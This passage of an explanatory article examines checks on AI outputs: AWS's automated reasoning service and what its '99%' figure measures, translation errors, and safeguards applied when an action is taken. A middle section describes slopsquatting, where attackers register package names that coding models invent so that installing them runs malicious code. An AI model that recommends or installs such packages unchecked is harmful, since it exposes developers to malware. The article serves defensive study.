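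$$M \wedge P \models C$$

Here $M$ is the policy, $P$ the premises and $C$ the conclusion. The verdict is Valid if $C$ must be true, Invalid if it must be false, and Satisfiable if it could be either. If the premises contradict the policy, the verdict is Impossible.

In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says she doesn't have enough. The low-season price is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, which brings the price to $32.50. A 10% tax raises it to $35.75, so the chatbot seems right so far.

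But the park also sells credits worth $1 each for $0.60. Using them reduces the discount to 25%, so the price including the fee becomes $38.125. She can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, which is within her budget. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. The service returned Satisfiable, with one scenario where she gets in and one where she doesn't. A person would probably call the answer wrong, since she is free to buy the credits.

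A Valid verdict doesn't show that the premises are true, because they come from the conversation. If a chatbot states that a patient's eGFR is 60, the solver uses 60 even if the chart has 27, just as a schema rule would. The railway solver avoids this problem by reading its values from the database.

### What "99%" measures

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy". The closest figure in the technical paper is 99.4%, but it isn't accuracy in the usual sense. An and colleagues call it *soundness* and define it as:

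$$1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1{,}689} = 99.4\%$$

A program that approves nothing would score 100% on this measure, so the next table also gives more familiar ones. The last row and the column for wrong approvals are calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Soundness | Good answers approved | Approvals that were wrong | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
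| AWS, three translations must agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% | 42.4% |
| AWS, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% | 50.2% |
| Three LLM judges must agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% | 52.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% | 83.8% |
| Approve nothing | 100% | 0% | – | 33.0% |

The service approved 179 answers, about one in 18 of them wrongly. If a company sent all the unapproved answers to a person, that person would have to review 89% of the total. An and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable trade-off for regulated industries, where a wrong approval is far worse than a delay. They may be right, but a customer who read only "99% accuracy" would expect very different results.

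These are also the vendor's own results, since nearly all the researchers work for AWS. The dataset isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by mechanically removing or reversing conditions, and they acknowledge that language models' real mistakes may look different. An independent test would need real chatbot answers, labeled by people with no stake in the result.

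Several hours spent correcting the translated version of Ryanair's refund policy by hand raised the share of good answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test included only 18 bad answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still plausibly be as high as 15%.

One correction involved an exception to a refund rule. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, but much later in the text it allows them for passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation turned these statements into two contradictory rules. As a result, the service reported the correct answer to a question about denied boarding as Impossible, which helped the reviewers find the problem.

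The service can also send its verdict back to the chatbot for another attempt. With policies from six businesses, three rounds raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%. However, the same checker labelled the revised answers, and each attempt is another chance for a wrong approval. On the main dataset, 14 questions could not be answered from the source text. After up to ten rounds, the service approved answers to one of them, while loops that used other methods approved answers to nine to 14.

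### Errors in translation

Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, so translation was a large source of error. But three models can misread a sentence in the same way. For example, the park's discount is for people older than 65. If the translation says "65 or older", the solver will reach the right verdict for every visitor except those who are exactly 65. Tests with visitors aged 40 and 70 wouldn't reveal the mistake. According to *LEANGUARD* (2026), which applies formal checks to the actions that AI agents propose, *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) trains a model to find wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

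*FOL-Proof* (2026) instead derives possible readings of a sentence through linguistic analysis. It certifies a translation only if the translation is logically equivalent to one of those readings, and it can also abstain. This does not resolve sentences with more than one reasonable reading. For example, Ryanair's policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, without saying whether this applies to people who took the flight anyway. *FOL-Proof* could certify a translation of either reading, and only the airline knows which one it meant.

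In June 2026, AWS added a tool that refines the descriptions of a policy's variables so that translations disagree less often (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This should reduce the number of answers that need human review, but translations that agree can still be wrong.

Developers also have to write their own code to act on the verdicts. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that the service returns findings but does not block anything. An application that only logs an Invalid verdict will still show the answer to the customer.

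### Packages that don't exist

Programmers build most software partly from *packages*, reusable code that they install by name. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript), two large registries that don't review first-time uploads. A coding model may recommend a single line, `pip install` followed by a package name. If the model invented the name and an attacker has registered it, running the line downloads the attacker's code and may execute it. This attack is called *slopsquatting*, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

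Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million package names the models recommended, 19.7% were not in the registries, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones.

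They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each another ten times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The repeated names are the most useful to an attacker, who can register one and wait for someone to install it. A validator that checks whether repeated samples agree would also accept these names.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was at 4.8% and, unlike the open models in 2024, did not lag behind the commercial ones. The comparison with 2024 is only approximate, because Spracklen and colleagues got many of their package names by asking the model which packages its code needed,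 while Churilov extracted them from the code and install commands.

Churilov's first published rates were about a quarter higher. He lowered them in November, mainly because he had counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, a program that imports `yaml` needs the package PyYAML. A validator that looks up import names in the registry would reject correct code for the same reason.

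All five models invented the same 104 package names. These make up about 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) had found that newer models mostly make one-off mistakes. Both findings can be right because most invented names are rare, but an attacker would care about the few that several models share.

Attackers have registered few of the 2,282 names so far. Within about six months, 25 appeared in a registry, at least one of them with malware. Researchers may have registered some of the 25 to keep attackers from using them. Perhaps more worrying, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

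### What a registry lookup can show

Looking up each package name before installing it catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. Once somebody does, the lookup succeeds, even though the package isn't the one the model was describing. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, recounts how the researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package as `huggingface-cli`, a name that models kept inventing, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

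Ordinary lookalike packages cause the same problem. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that looks up each name and then uses a second program to judge its features and registry data. Half of the names that the detector flagged would have passed the lookup alone, because they were already on PyPI as low-quality packages with names resembling those of well-known projects.

Preventing invented names during generation has the same limit. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that retrieval cut the rate of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models. *PackMonitor* (2026) is meant to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model's output as it is generated. But a model that can write only registered names may still write the wrong one, or one registered by an attacker, much as a bare PubMed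 ID nearly always leads to some article, whether or not it is the intended one.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) suggests a useful clue, since it also counts a package as hallucinated if somebody first registered it after the model's training data ends. The model can't have learned about that package, so the match is either luck or an attack, unless the model found it through a search. Other checks help with different parts of the problem:

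| Check | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Packages that nobody in the organisation has reviewed | An approved package that is wrong for the task |
| Pinned version and file hash | A later release or a swapped file | Malware in the version that someone pinned |
| Provenance (a signed record of who built the package, and from what source) | A package that didn't come from the expected project | A dishonest or compromised project |
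| Installation in an isolated environment | Access to passwords and other systems during installation | Malware that waits until the software is in use |

For fully automatic installation, an approved list with pinned versions is probably the best starting point. It would have blocked `huggingface-cli` whether or not anyone had registered it. It will also block useful new packages, which a person then has to review. The list has to include the dependencies of each approved package too.

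### Controls at the moment of action

Any validator that reads untrusted text can itself be misled by it, so some limits should hold whatever the validator decides.

The account that carries out an action should have as few permissions as possible. CLEARSY's interface keeps the official rules and scenarios out of the model's control, but it still includes tools that delete entries and reset the simulator's database. A model that only suggests edits could work with just one tool for reading and another for submitting proposals. Similarly, a clinical model could draft a prescription without being able to sign it, and a program that installs packages doesn't need the company's passwords.

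A dry run shows what an action would do before it is taken. Loading a scenario into CLEARSY's simulator is one example. Another is `pip install --dry-run`, which lists what pip would install, including packages the model never mentioned. This command isn't entirely safe and should also run in isolation, because pip may have to run a package's build code to find its dependencies.

Then the software has to check that the situation hasn't changed since the test. For the two balise edits, it could number each version of the database and store with each proposal the number of the version it was tested against. If both edits were tested against version 17, committing the first creates version 18, so the software refuses the second and tests it again, which reveals the 4-metre gap. The software has to compare the version numbers and commit the edit in a single step, or another edit could be committed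 in between. For the metformin patient, the software would fetch the latest eGFR just before sending the order, and stop if there was no recent result.

Irreversible actions should wait for a person's approval. The person needs to see the exact action, such as the package's name and version or the old and new dose, rather than the model's description of it. If the action changes after approval, the approval should lapse.

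For everything else, the software should save the old state and have a tested way to restore it. This works better for restoring records than for reversing their effects. Uninstalling a malicious package doesn't recover a stolen password, and cancelling a prescription doesn't reverse the effects of tablets the patient has already taken.

Even restoring a record can cause an error if other edits have followed. Suppose the software moves the first balise from 100 metres to 98, and an engineer then moves the second from 106 to 103. The gap is 5 metres, so both edits pass. Undoing only the first edit would leave the balises 3 metres apart, which is too close, so the solver has to check the undo too.
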